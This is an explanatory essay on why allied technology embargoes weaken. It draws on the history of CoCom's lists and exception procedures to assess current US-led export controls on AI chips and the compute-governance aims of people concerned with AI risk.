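# Why allied technology embargoes weaken, and what that means for controls on AI chips

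## What is a technology denial coalition, and why do AI chip controls need one?

A technology denial coalition is a group of supplier states that agree to withhold certain technology from a target state. The longest-lived was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, an informal body through which the United States and its allies ran an embargo against the Soviet bloc and China from 1949 to 1994. The looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Since October 2022 the United States has been trying to build a narrower coalition to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The United States needs partners because foreign firms make most of the machines, memory and finished chips involved.

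Such coalitions are hard to hold together because every member gives up sales, some far more than others, and firms in strict countries can lose customers to competitors in laxer ones.

### Licences, lists and backfilling

A government controls exports by publishing a list of goods and technology that exporters may not send to certain destinations without a licence. Officials then grant or refuse each application, so a listing becomes a ban only when they adopt a policy of refusing. The American list is the Commerce Control List, and advanced AI chips fall under two of its entries, 3A090 and 4A090. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that these entries use performance thresholds to define the restricted items.

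Most of the technology at issue is dual-use. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American statute on dual-use exports, applies that term to items that have civilian uses but can also serve armed forces, terrorists, police or the makers of weapons of mass destruction. AI chips qualify because the same processor can train a translation model or a model that picks out targets in satellite images. The controls also cover know-how, such as how to design a product or run a production process.

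In *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, Casey (2023) finds that the United States has controlled exports to keep goods from a foreign buyer, to keep its own firms out of a trade, or to signal disapproval. A government can do the last two alone. For example, the US restriction on exporting horses for slaughter serves its moral purpose whether or not other countries sell horses. But a government acting alone cannot keep goods from a buyer who can get them from another country.

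Lam Research of California and Tokyo Electron of Japan both make the etching machines that a Chinese chip factory (a "fab") needs. If the United States forbids Lam to sell to the fab but Japan doesn't restrict Tokyo Electron, the fab buys the Japanese machine. Lam loses the sale, and Tokyo Electron gains revenue to spend on its next model. Taking sales that another country has forbidden its own firms to make is called backfilling. An embargo by one country may still have a small effect because, as Casey notes, fewer sellers can mean a higher price. Since 1969, Congress has required presidents to consider whether a good is available from other sources before they control its export.

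Maintenance work is a current example of the imbalance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that the American firms Lam, KLA and Applied Materials are not allowed to service machines in China's advanced fabs, while Tokyo Electron and the Dutch firm ASML still do. Servicing brings in up to a quarter of a company's income.

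Over a longer period, a unilateral control can create foreign competitors that make it ineffective. A 2007 US Defense Department report concluded that strict American controls on space technology had encouraged other countries, many of them allies, to build their own satellite industries, which now sell worldwide. Some analysts dispute that finding, and Casey points out that few empirical studies measure the overall cost of export controls. An earlier survey by the same congressional research office put the direct losses at between 0.007% and 0.2% of US GDP. These losses are small for the country, but they fall on a handful of firms, which lobby against the controls.

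### Who makes an AI chip

The finished product is an accelerator, a processor built to do the arithmetic of AI models in bulk. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, a leading accelerator needs three manufactured inputs: a logic die (the silicon that does the computing), stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging that joins them. Making these inputs depends on chip designers, their software and the machines in the fabs.

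American firms dominate design more than any other step in making AI chips. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares shipments in the last quarter of 2025 in "H100 equivalents", which convert each chip's peak speed into a number of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, about 65.5% of the total, followed by Google with 976,000, AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and China's Huawei with 132,000. The four American firms had about 97% of the total, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that real performance can differ from peak speed. This lead in design is not enough for Washington to act alone, because Huawei's place on the list means that China already has a capable designer. Denial therefore has to work through manufacturing.

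Engineers lay out the billions of transistors on a chip with specialised software called electronic design automation (EDA). *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the combined market share of Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which has a German parent, at over 85%. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026) puts the top three's share at 74%. *EDA Market Primer* counts the software firm Ansys as part of Synopsys, which may explain some of the gap.

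A fab then prints the circuit onto a silicon wafer with light, a step called lithography. The newest machines, which only ASML makes, use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), whose short wavelength allows finer patterns. The previous generation uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and its best version, immersion DUV, is the most advanced that China has been able to buy. Akimitsu measures the market concentration of each step with the index that antitrust authorities use, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. EUV lithography scores 10,000, the maximum, and American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

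Between rounds of printing, other machines etch away material and deposit new films a few atoms thick until the chip's layers are complete. Lam, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron compete to sell these machines, while KLA makes machines that inspect the result. Etching and deposition tools are a weaker choke point than lithography. The five largest makers of chipmaking equipment of all kinds hold about 70% of sales. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may be slower and China would struggle to build enough of them quickly. It sees no such substitute in lithography.

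Most chip designers own no factories and send their designs to a contract manufacturer, or foundry. For advanced chips, that is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI. For chips of all grades, TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's Samsung 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, 5.4%. SMIC's revenue grew 20% in three months, but much of that growth came from parts for personal computers and from the less advanced chips that surround an AI processor, so it is poor evidence about SMIC's ability to make the processors themselves.

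High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of ordinary memory chips, called DRAM, placed close to the logic die so that data reaches it quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists three suppliers for the second quarter of 2026: SK Hynix with 50%, Samsung with 33% and the American firm Micron with 18% (the figures are rounded). Samsung may have overtaken SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, according to an estimate that the brokerage Bernstein based on Korean export statistics, reported in Kwon (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The change would not matter for an embargo, since both firms are South Korean. The Chinese firm to watch is CXMT, which is not among the HBM suppliers listed but raised its share of the DRAM market from 4% to 10% in a year.

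TSMC also does about 90% of the advanced packaging, using a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. It concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip output that year. This also makes them attractive points of control. A restriction on HBM falls almost entirely on AI chips, whereas a restriction on logic dies would also affect phones and laptops.

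If the United States acted alone and could restrict only firms on its own soil, China could in principle buy EUV machines from the Netherlands, etchers from Japan, finished dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who oversaw the first rounds of controls, said she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan", Korea or Europe.

China holds choke points too. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. It put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. Any government that joins the coalition has to consider that China might retaliate against it in a similar way.

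### The American legal tools

The United States has also tried to rely less on allied consent by writing rules that apply outside its borders, three of which matter most.

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people that American officials consider a threat to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them, even with items that other buyers in the same country could get without one. The list includes Huawei, the memory-chip maker YMTC and the chip-equipment maker Naura. Washington added 140 companies in one day in December 2024.

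Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product needs an American licence, as if it were exported from the United States, when controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. That share is normally 25%, or 10% for products going to a few heavily sanctioned countries. Washington has lowered the threshold to zero for some goods.

The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) applies to products based on how they were made. A chip with no American parts can fall under it if the factory used American software or machines, or machines that are themselves the product of American technology. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the loophole the rule addressed, which let Chinese firms obtain controlled tools and spare parts from American companies through partners abroad. The December 2024 version covers foreign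 chipmaking tools that contain "any amount of U.S.-origin integrated circuits". It counts a chip as U.S.-origin if it was made with American machines, which by CSIS's reading includes practically every chip in the world.

On paper, then, Washington can claim authority over a Dutch lithography machine sold to Shanghai. No allied government has a comparable rule, and the effect of such a claim depends on whether the firm and its government are willing to comply.

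### What people concerned with AI risk want from the controls

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave the official motive in December 2023, when she said of China's progress in AI and chips, "No way are we going to let them catch up." People whose main concern is the danger of AI itself often support the controls instead because compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, is the part of AI development that a government can most easily find, count and withhold. Unlike an algorithm, which researchers can copy in seconds, a hundred thousand accelerators have to be manufactured, and very few factories make them.

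In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks governments to keep the ability to stop AI development by agreement if they come to think the risk unacceptable, rather than to stop it today. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model, so the practical time to intervene is before or during training. In the regime he describes, states forbid training runs above a compute threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and check on one another. Steering AI development by controlling or monitoring who obtains compute is called compute governance. Its supporters want export controls to provide delay, visibility and leverage for an agreement.

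Delaying a rival's progress toward dangerous capabilities leaves more time for safety research and diplomacy. There seems to be a gap to preserve. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* reported in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This figure compares two sites rather than two countries, and it cannot show how much of the difference the controls caused.

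The advantage also fades over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three to sixty each year. A developer with 7% of a competitor's compute needs about a fourteenfold cut to match the competitor's current capability. With access to the same algorithms, that takes roughly two and a half years at the slow rate and eight months at the fast one. The competitor will have advanced by then, so the gap may persist. But if some fixed level of capability is dangerous in itself, the developer with less compute still reaches it.

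Visibility means knowing where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than twenty fabs that matter for AI chips, few enough to watch, and Barnett thinks tracking new chips as they leave the factory is considerably easier than finding those already sold. Export controls depend on someone being able to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, notice when the chip passes through a third country, and stop a banned customer from renting the same capacity over the internet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

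One hope is that control of the chip supply will provide the leverage for a treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, that would build on the existing controls. Chips are better suited to supply controls than nuclear dual-use goods are, because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has between 6 and 59.

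These aims conflict. The same proposal concedes that denial encourages smuggling, research into doing more with less compute, and the building of domestic supply chains. Each new Chinese fab that runs on Chinese tools makes the world's chip production harder to track and gives Beijing less reason to sign an agreement in return for access. A coalition that wants only delay can accept these effects in return for a few years of effective controls, but one that hopes for an agreement has to keep China as a customer, or at least a possible one.

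## How did CoCom work, and how did its list change?

CoCom's members wanted to delay the Soviet bloc's military buildup. *The Consultative Group* (1955), a secret Commerce Department staff study, acknowledged that export controls could not stop the buildup, only limit its extent and speed.

In March 1948 the United States, acting on its own, began to require licences for exports to Europe, and its cabinet decided to seek parallel controls from the main alternative suppliers, Western Europe and Canada. American officials then negotiated country by country. Britain and France drew up a joint list early in 1949, but it was much shorter than the American one. In October 1949 the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium met in Paris and formed the Consultative Group, a council of ministers, which they made permanent a month later. The Group set up a working body, the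 Coordinating Committee (CoCom), which first met in February 1950.

Luxembourg also belonged from the start, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), then an advisory agency of the US Congress. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined early in 1950, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. The fifteen members were eventually Japan and all of NATO except Iceland. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989. Sweden and Switzerland made some of the controlled goods but stayed out to protect their neutrality, cooperating informally and somewhat unpredictably.

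CoCom had no treaty. Its members followed its decisions under a "gentlemen's agreement" that OTA doubted they had ever written down. Several European governments preferred this because they doubted that the embargo was legal, or feared that it would compromise a neutral foreign policy. A treaty would also have needed ratification. West German officials told OTA in the late 1970s that a formal CoCom would probably collapse, since France would refuse to acknowledge it in public and parliaments would have to debate the embargo openly. Italy's government was even more reluctant to admit its membership, perhaps because the Communist Party had just won nearly a third of the national vote. Secrecy let governments join an embargo that their own voters might have rejected, but the informal arrangement also meant that members had no legal duty to follow CoCom's decisions, and outsiders could not easily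 tell whether they did.

The committee sat in Paris in continuous session, and its delegates were mid-level diplomats and technical specialists. *East-West Trade Controls* (1955), by Walter DeLany, the retired admiral in charge of the American side of the controls, mentions only a small secretariat that worked all year round. The ministers' group soon stopped meeting. Washington put forward most of the proposals and supplied much of the technical and intelligence support. Most other governments kept no comparable delegation in Paris and, in the Commerce Department's view, took part only when their own interests were at stake.

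During the Korean War, CoCom's members added a China Committee, ChinCom, which ran a stricter embargo against China than CoCom ran against the Soviet Union. Britain stopped following the stricter rules in 1957, and afterwards the same list applied to both countries.

### How an item got onto the list, and off it

CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for nuclear materials and equipment, and one for industrial goods. Members rarely argued about the munitions and nuclear lists. The industrial list covered dual-use goods such as jet engines and computers, and was divided into International Lists I, II and III. Members agreed not to sell anything on List I to the bloc without CoCom's permission. They could sell List II goods up to a fixed quantity. They could sell List III goods freely, provided they watched how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

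By the 1980s CoCom had more levels of permission. *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a 1987 study from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, reports that exports of the most sophisticated goods needed every member's approval. For less sophisticated goods, a government only had to notify CoCom 30 days before shipment. For the least sophisticated, it made its own decision and sent CoCom monthly statistics.

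According to the same study, an item qualified for listing if its main use was in making or operating arms, if it contained unique know-how that would directly help the bloc to make them, or if the bloc lacked it, needed it for weapons and was unlikely to make up the shortage within a reasonable time. The last test left plenty of room for argument because it depended on a forecast of Soviet industry.

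OTA describes the procedure for the 1979 review. A member that wanted to add a machine tool to the list, or remove one, submitted a proposal at least four months before the review began. Other members could make counterproposals, but only on items already raised. Delegates worked through the proposals and circulated a draft of what they had agreed. If two countries concurred, they could reopen an item in the draft. The text took effect 60 days after all the members accepted it.

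Before taking a position, the US government had technical groups from several departments study each item. They asked who else could make it (in neutral and communist countries as well as among the members), what its civilian and military uses were, whether Soviet engineers could copy it from a sample, and whether anyone could realistically control its export. These groups tended to dissolve between reviews, so the American position was often late. CoCom reviewed the whole list every three years or so until 1985, when it began reviewing a quarter of it each year.

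Every change to the list needed unanimous consent. When members could not agree on an item in the 1954 review, DeLany told Congress, it kept its previous status. Any one member could therefore block a change, whether that was Denmark opposing an addition or the United States opposing a deletion. American diplomats dealt with holdouts by lobbying capitals one at a time, sometimes at the highest level, until only one member still objected. This worked in a number of cases, but not all. The Commerce Department still considered the unanimity rule indispensable, because governments would not have joined a body that could outvote them on their own trade.

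CoCom's members bargained over changes to the list in the 1954 review. The United States, Britain and France agreed on criteria in March, before the other members met. After the ministers' meeting in April, Hughes (1954), the American special representative in Europe, reported to Washington that Canada and Italy had backed most of the American position and that the Germans were generally favourable. Denmark wanted as few controls as possible. Japan and Portugal would judge each issue by its effect on their trade with China. Britain wanted to release items as soon as members agreed on them, whereas Washington wanted to hold all the changes until the end. By July the two governments had agreed that new items had to go onto the list no later than the old ones came off (State Department, 1954).

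The new lists took effect in August. The embargo list fell from about 260 items to about 170, the quantity list from 90 to 20 and the surveillance list from 100 to 60. According to the Commerce Department, governments expected a long period of tension short of war, had surplus goods to sell, and thought they could enforce a shorter list better. The United States got tighter enforcement in the same package, including new checks on goods in transit and on deals that members' residents arranged abroad.

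CoCom had no power to punish anyone. Each government wrote the agreed items into its own law, licensed its own exporters and prosecuted its own smugglers. When Washington suspected another government of breaking the rules, senior diplomats took it up in private. The members shared some paperwork. For example, if a Dutch firm bought a controlled machine from an American one, the Dutch government certified that the machine would enter the Netherlands and come under Dutch export control. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, only the United States, of the seventeen eventual members, also controlled the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another.

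### What held the members together

Most members belonged to a military alliance against the country they were embargoing. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) point out in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that crises over Berlin, Cuba and the Middle East kept them aware of the danger of war. Even in the late 1970s, when détente had made the embargo unpopular, the officials OTA interviewed in Bonn and Paris disagreed with Washington about dual-use goods, but none questioned the need to keep weapons from the bloc.

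The members also had little trade to lose. Lind and Mastanduno put commerce with the Warsaw Pact at no more than 10% of the members' total trade. DeLany reported that the non-communist world's trade with the Soviet bloc and China fell from 7.2% of its total in 1938 to 3.5% in 1948 and 2.3% in the year to June 1955. He blamed Soviet policy rather than the embargo, since much of the fall came before the controls and Moscow was redirecting its trade to its satellites. DeLany had a programme to defend, but the embargo could not have caused the part of the fall that came before it. Despite the low average, parts of Western Europe still relied on the East for grain, timber and coal in 1949.

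American aid made these losses easier to accept. The table compares American aid to Western Europe and the region's trade with Eastern Europe (exports plus imports), in billions of dollars. The figures are from OTA, which took them from the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson.

| Year | Economic aid | Military aid | Trade with Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.3 | none | 1.8 |
| 1950 | 3.8 | under 0.1 | 1.5 |
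| 1951 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1952 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1953 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 1954 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 1955 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In the year the allies agreed to form CoCom, the aid they received was worth more than three times their trade with the East. Total aid stayed larger than that trade until 1955, but economic aid alone had fallen below it by 1952, and by 1955 about three-quarters of the remaining aid was military. The comparison probably understates the influence of the early aid, because aid was largely a gift, whereas Western Europe had to pay for its imports from the East, and the embargo covered only part of the trade.

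Congress tried to use the threat of ending aid explicitly. The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, or Battle Act, passed the Senate by 55 votes to 16 and became law in October 1951, according to the State Department. It required Washington to end aid to any country that shipped arms or nuclear materials to the bloc. For other embargoed goods, the president could let aid continue if stopping it would harm American security. Allies shipped some of these goods, about three-quarters of them by value under commitments that predated the Act's lists. No president ever cut off aid. OTA could not determine whether the threat had deterred larger sales or whether presidents had wanted to avoid a fight with their allies.

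The United States could also put quieter pressure on its allies through its own export licences. In July 1950 it held up a licence for machinery to make ball bearings in Italy while its embassy in Rome asked whether Italy meant to export bearings to the East (State Department 1950). This kind of pressure worked because the United States was then the only source of many advanced products.

Both means of pressure weakened as Europe and Japan recovered, and by 1979 OTA judged that any leverage from aid was gone. CoCom lasted another fifteen years, so aid cannot fully explain its survival. OTA's interviews suggest other reasons, though it calls them impressionistic. Some West German officials thought Japan would be less careful about sales to Eastern Europe without CoCom. Japanese governments could point to the list when China pressed them for ships or aircraft they did not want to sell. Each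 member therefore benefited from the others being bound too, because this reduced the risk of backfilling, and Washington did not have to pay for that benefit.

### Did the list keep growing?

Lind and Mastanduno argue that a coalition's list tends to grow even when its founders mean to keep it narrow, and that a longer list is harder to enforce and gives members more reason to defect.

In 1976 a Defense Department task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, recommended that the United States control the know-how for designing and making products rather than the products themselves. This would have widened the range of technology subject to control, because civilian and military industry overlap and the same know-how serves tractors and tanks. The Bucy report even recommended controls on ordinary commercial computers, on the grounds that using them improved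 the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. The Defense Department later compiled the Militarily Critical Technologies List, which covered fifteen broad areas such as software, sensors and computer networks.

Leaders also use export controls to punish conduct unrelated to the listed goods. American law had named foreign policy as a purpose of export controls since 1949, as the National Academies noted in 1991. Presidents Carter and Reagan used controls to respond to the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland. In July 1978 Carter blocked the American firm Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision the following April, but a French firm got the contract.

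The remaining cause is domestic politics. Western companies equipped a truck factory on the Kama River during détente, when officials considered such equipment harmless. In 1979 its trucks carried Soviet units into Afghanistan, and members of Congress who had always distrusted détente used this to argue against it. Officials learned that they were more likely to ruin their careers by approving a sale than by refusing one. The Defense Department was still insisting on controls over personal computers in the 1980s, when shops all over the world sold them.

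These cases show the pressure, but the number of listed items changed differently, according to an estimate by the political scientists Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre that OTA reproduces.

| Date | Items on CoCom's embargo list | Change since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | first count |
| November 1951 | 270 | +184 |
| January 1952 | 285 | +15 |
| March 1954 | 265 | −20 |
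| August 1954 | 170 | −95 |
| March 1958 | 181 | +11 |
| July 1958 | 118 | −63 |
| August 1965 | 161 | +43 |
| September 1969 | 156 | −5 |
| September 1972 | 151 | −5 |
| March 1976 | 149 | −2 |

The list more than tripled in just over two years, mostly during the Korean War, then lost well over half its entries by July 1958. It grew again by about a third between 1958 and 1965, a period that included the Berlin and Cuban crises, and then shrank slowly. The list was 73% longer in 1976 than in 1949, but the 1949 figure dates from before CoCom's first meeting, when its members were still writing the list. From 1952 onwards the list generally shrank, with large cuts in 1990.

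These counts are limited evidence because they stop in 1976, before nearly all of Lind and Mastanduno's cases, and because they measure entries rather than trade. One entry can cover a single kind of electrical pulse generator or a whole class of computers, and the Carter administration said in 1978 that most changes in a review only updated technical descriptions. An entry that nobody updates can still cover more goods each year, because ordinary products improve until they cross its threshold. The National Academies found something like this in the United States, where controls covered a growing share of commercial exports as civilian industry overtook the military in many technologies. This effect played a part in the dispute over personal computers, because the unanimity rule let the Pentagon keep widening the embargo in practice just by refusing to relax an old entry.

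Unanimity had the opposite effect on additions to the list. When Washington tried to extend CoCom's controls from products to know-how, other members replied that their governments had no legal authority over know-how and that nobody could separate it from the product. Canada, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan spent years asking for a much shorter list. With few exceptions, they controlled only what CoCom had agreed to control, while the United States kept its own additional controls on products and technology.

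Lind and Mastanduno's argument fits the American list better than it fits CoCom's. The pressure to expand came mostly from Washington, and the allies' veto kept much of what it wanted to add off the common list. As a result, American firms lost orders to allied firms for goods that only the American list controlled. Today's chip controls have no common list and no such veto. Lind and Mastanduno note that Washington has usually announced its rules before its partners announced theirs, and that Chinese firms have used the interval to stockpile.

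## How did exceptions loosen the embargo?

A CoCom member that wanted to sell something on the embargo list could ask the other members for an exception, which allowed that one sale. Between 1974 and 1977 members made more than 5,000 requests, and CoCom refused 101 of them.

### How a member got an exception

A firm that had a communist buyer for something on the embargo list applied to its own government for an exception. The government could take the case to Paris, where delegates met weekly to consider requests. Each government reviewed every request and recommended that CoCom approve all, part or none of it. Approval had to be unanimous, so one objection could stop a sale. As *Multilateral Export Control Policy* explains, an exception applied only once, so a firm that found a second buyer for the same machine had to apply again.

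The applicant tried to show that the item no longer mattered much militarily, or that this buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. American officials looked at the item's technical specifications, the buyer and its purpose, and whether the buyer could get something similar outside CoCom. The departments of State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury reviewed each request, whether it came from the United States or another country, with advice from the CIA. If they disagreed, the case went to successively more senior officials.

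CoCom's rules gave members 18 days to decide on a request. If they had not decided by then, they took the case up again two weeks later, and after that the requesting government could allow extensions a week at a time. The United States missed these deadlines more often than any other member. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, studied 76 requests from 1977 and found that the American delegation often could not explain why its government was taking so long. Some of the officials responsible did not know the deadlines existed. Some foreign governments and firms blamed the bureaucracy, but others suspected Washington of holding up their sales to help American competitors.

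By the 1980s, governments could make some less sensitive sales with only a notice or a monthly report to CoCom. The National Academies describe two other fast routes for goods that CoCom still reviewed. Members promised "favorable consideration" to goods just below the strictest level if the sale met published conditions. A government could also ask CoCom to review a new product by make and model within 45 days, and if the product passed, later sales of that model needed little or no scrutiny.

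A government could also go ahead with a sale that CoCom had refused by declaring a "national interest exception". A State Department official told OTA that members had done this about 12 times in 30 years. Much more often, governments kept awkward cases away from the committee, either because they decided they did not need to ask or because they preferred to settle the matter with other governments at a high level. Britain chose high-level talks when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

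### What the figures show

CoCom published nothing about individual exception requests, but *Multilateral Export Control Policy* reproduces totals for four years. The totals separate American requests from those of other members but do not break the latter down by country.

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | American requests | Value of approved exceptions ($ million) |
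|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 567 | 119 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 798 | 185 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 457 | 162 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 419 | 214 |
| Total | 5,322 | 4,609 | 101 | 132 | 480 | 2,241 | 680 |

CoCom refused 101 exception requests in these four years, or 1.9% of the total. The rate is 2.1% without withdrawn and pending requests. None of the refused requests were American, and the refusal rate for other members was 3.3%. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977.

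These rates understate the embargo's effect, because firms and governments had little reason to submit requests they expected to fail, and some withdrew requests before the committee could reject them. In 1976 the 36 withdrawn requests were worth $187 million, more than the $162 million of all 884 approved ones. The average withdrawn request was worth about $5.2 million and the average approved one about $183,000. Nearly all the withdrawn value came from members other than the United States. Some of those deals may have collapsed for ordinary commercial reasons, but CoCom seems to have approved small sales more readily than large ones.

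CoCom approved 4,423 exceptions from 1971 to 1975. Of these, 2,889 came in 1974 and 1975, so the first three years averaged about 500 each. Approvals peaked at 1,646 in 1975 and came to 1,035 in 1978. They passed a thousand in 1974, 1975 and 1978, but never reached two thousand in any year of the decade for which figures exist. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by Lind and Mastanduno, overstates the growth when it says that exceptions "proliferated into the thousands annually" during the détente of the 1970s.

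The value of approved exceptions grew from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, although inflation accounts for some of the increase. Much of the growth came from computers, which rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977. Computers made up most of the 1977 total. OTA put their share at 63%, although $168 million is 79% of its own figure for all approved exceptions.

### Why the strictest member asked so often

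The United States had the longest national control list and a reputation for wanting the tightest embargo, yet it made 42% of the requests for exceptions between 1974 and 1977. According to OTA, this was because computers were among the most common entries on the list, and American firms were the preferred or only supplier of many of them. American sales were smaller than average, however, making up 43% of approved exceptions in 1977 but only 26% of their value.

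Lind and Mastanduno argue that American requests for exceptions encouraged other members to make more of their own. The figures are consistent with this. American requests peaked at 798 in 1975 and fell to 457 in 1976, while other members' requests peaked at 1,000 and fell to 600 in the same years. But détente was raising communist demand for machines from all Western suppliers, so American and other requests could have moved together without one causing the other.

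The figures show little sign that other members retaliated against American objections by blocking sales of American computers. They probably had more to gain by approving those sales, because an American sale gave them a good argument for making a similar one themselves.

Officials took earlier exceptions into account when deciding on new sales. In 1972 an American company applied to sell milling machines, some of them numerically controlled (guided by coded instructions), to the Kama River truck factory. According to GAO's *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), the officials reviewing the case noted that another CoCom member had already obtained exceptions for numerically controlled machines. They also knew that the government was considering a proposal to remove such machines from the CoCom list. Everyone on the committee except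 the Defense Department's representative seemed to favour looser controls, and the company got its licences.

The United States also allowed sales that American businessmen later appear to have held against its allies. In March 1972 President Nixon withdrew American objections to other members' proposals to sell Poland the technology for making integrated circuits. His decision, which the Defense and Commerce departments both opposed, opened the way for the first export of this technology to the Soviet bloc. At the end of the decade, American businessmen were citing a French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland as evidence that other members applied the rules loosely. They were probably referring to a sale that Nixon had cleared.

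### The Bryant grinding machines

One of the most publicised American sales of the period involved Bryant Grinder, whose machines made tiny, very precise ball bearings. The bearings had many civilian uses but were also needed for missile guidance systems. The Commerce Department had revoked licences for similar machines in 1961 because of their military uses.

In 1972 the company applied again, and the committee of officials from several departments unanimously recommended refusal, even though it had evidence that several foreign companies made comparable machines. The recommendation reached the White House just before Nixon visited Moscow, and nobody acted on it. After his return, the administration decided to reconsider the case on the grounds that the Soviets could buy comparable machines elsewhere. According to GAO, this contradicted Nixon's stated policy that foreign availability could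 not justify a sale that would contribute significantly to Soviet military power.

The Commerce Department sent a technician to a Swiss bearing manufacturer that had reportedly sold bearings and grinders to the Soviet Union. He watched a Swiss and an American grinder working side by side and concluded "without reservation" that they were comparable. The American manufacturer and its trade association agreed, though both had an interest in the sale. The Defense Department then dropped its objection without considering whether the Swiss might be persuaded to stop selling. The committee met again and reversed itself with little discussion. Commerce issued the licences four months after the unanimous vote to refuse them.

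Lind and Mastanduno describe this as one of CoCom's exceptions, but the GAO account suggests that CoCom did not control the machines, because a recent attempt to add them to its controls had failed. If that is right, the United States was waiving its own control and needed no other member's consent, so the case is better evidence about unilateral controls than about exceptions. Switzerland was outside CoCom, and the members had declined to restrict their own firms, so an American refusal would have kept out only American machines.

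The officials who approved the sale knew it would probably ease a Soviet military shortage of precision bearings, and Lind and Mastanduno think it likely improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. How much harm the American decision did depends on whether the Swiss machines were as good as the American ones and whether the Soviets could have bought enough of them. One technician's visit could not establish how many were available. Officials already knew about the foreign machines when they voted to refuse the sale, so the machines' availability doesn't explain why they changed their minds. The main change was in relations with Moscow.

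### Computers for China

Computers for China were a clearer case of exceptions, because CoCom controlled them and several members wanted to sell them. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) traces the negotiations through the archives of five countries. CoCom had dropped its stricter rules for China in 1957, but in 1969 it adopted a new set covering 42 items to hinder Chinese nuclear testing. Japan and Britain had already been pressing for looser controls on computers. American delegates replied that China should get no CoCom-controlled computers, because they could improve its nuclear warheads and missile accuracy.

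By 1972 the State Department had concluded that the special rules for China hurt American firms more than their competitors. The embargo covered the most sophisticated computers, which were often American, while simpler models from other countries fell below its thresholds. By March 1975 members had removed 41 of the 42 items under these rules, leaving only computers. A year earlier, the United States had stopped treating China more strictly than the Soviet Union in its own computer licensing.

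Sellers could cite oil exploration as a civilian purpose in their applications, because oil companies use computers to process seismic surveys. In 1974 the French and Canadian subsidiaries of an American firm, Control Data Corporation (CDC), competed to sell China a large computer for offshore exploration, and the French subsidiary won a $6.7 million contract. The next year another American firm, Burroughs, applied to sell China its B-7700 computer, arguing that it was no more powerful than machines already sold to the Soviet Union. An American review board refused the application that September.

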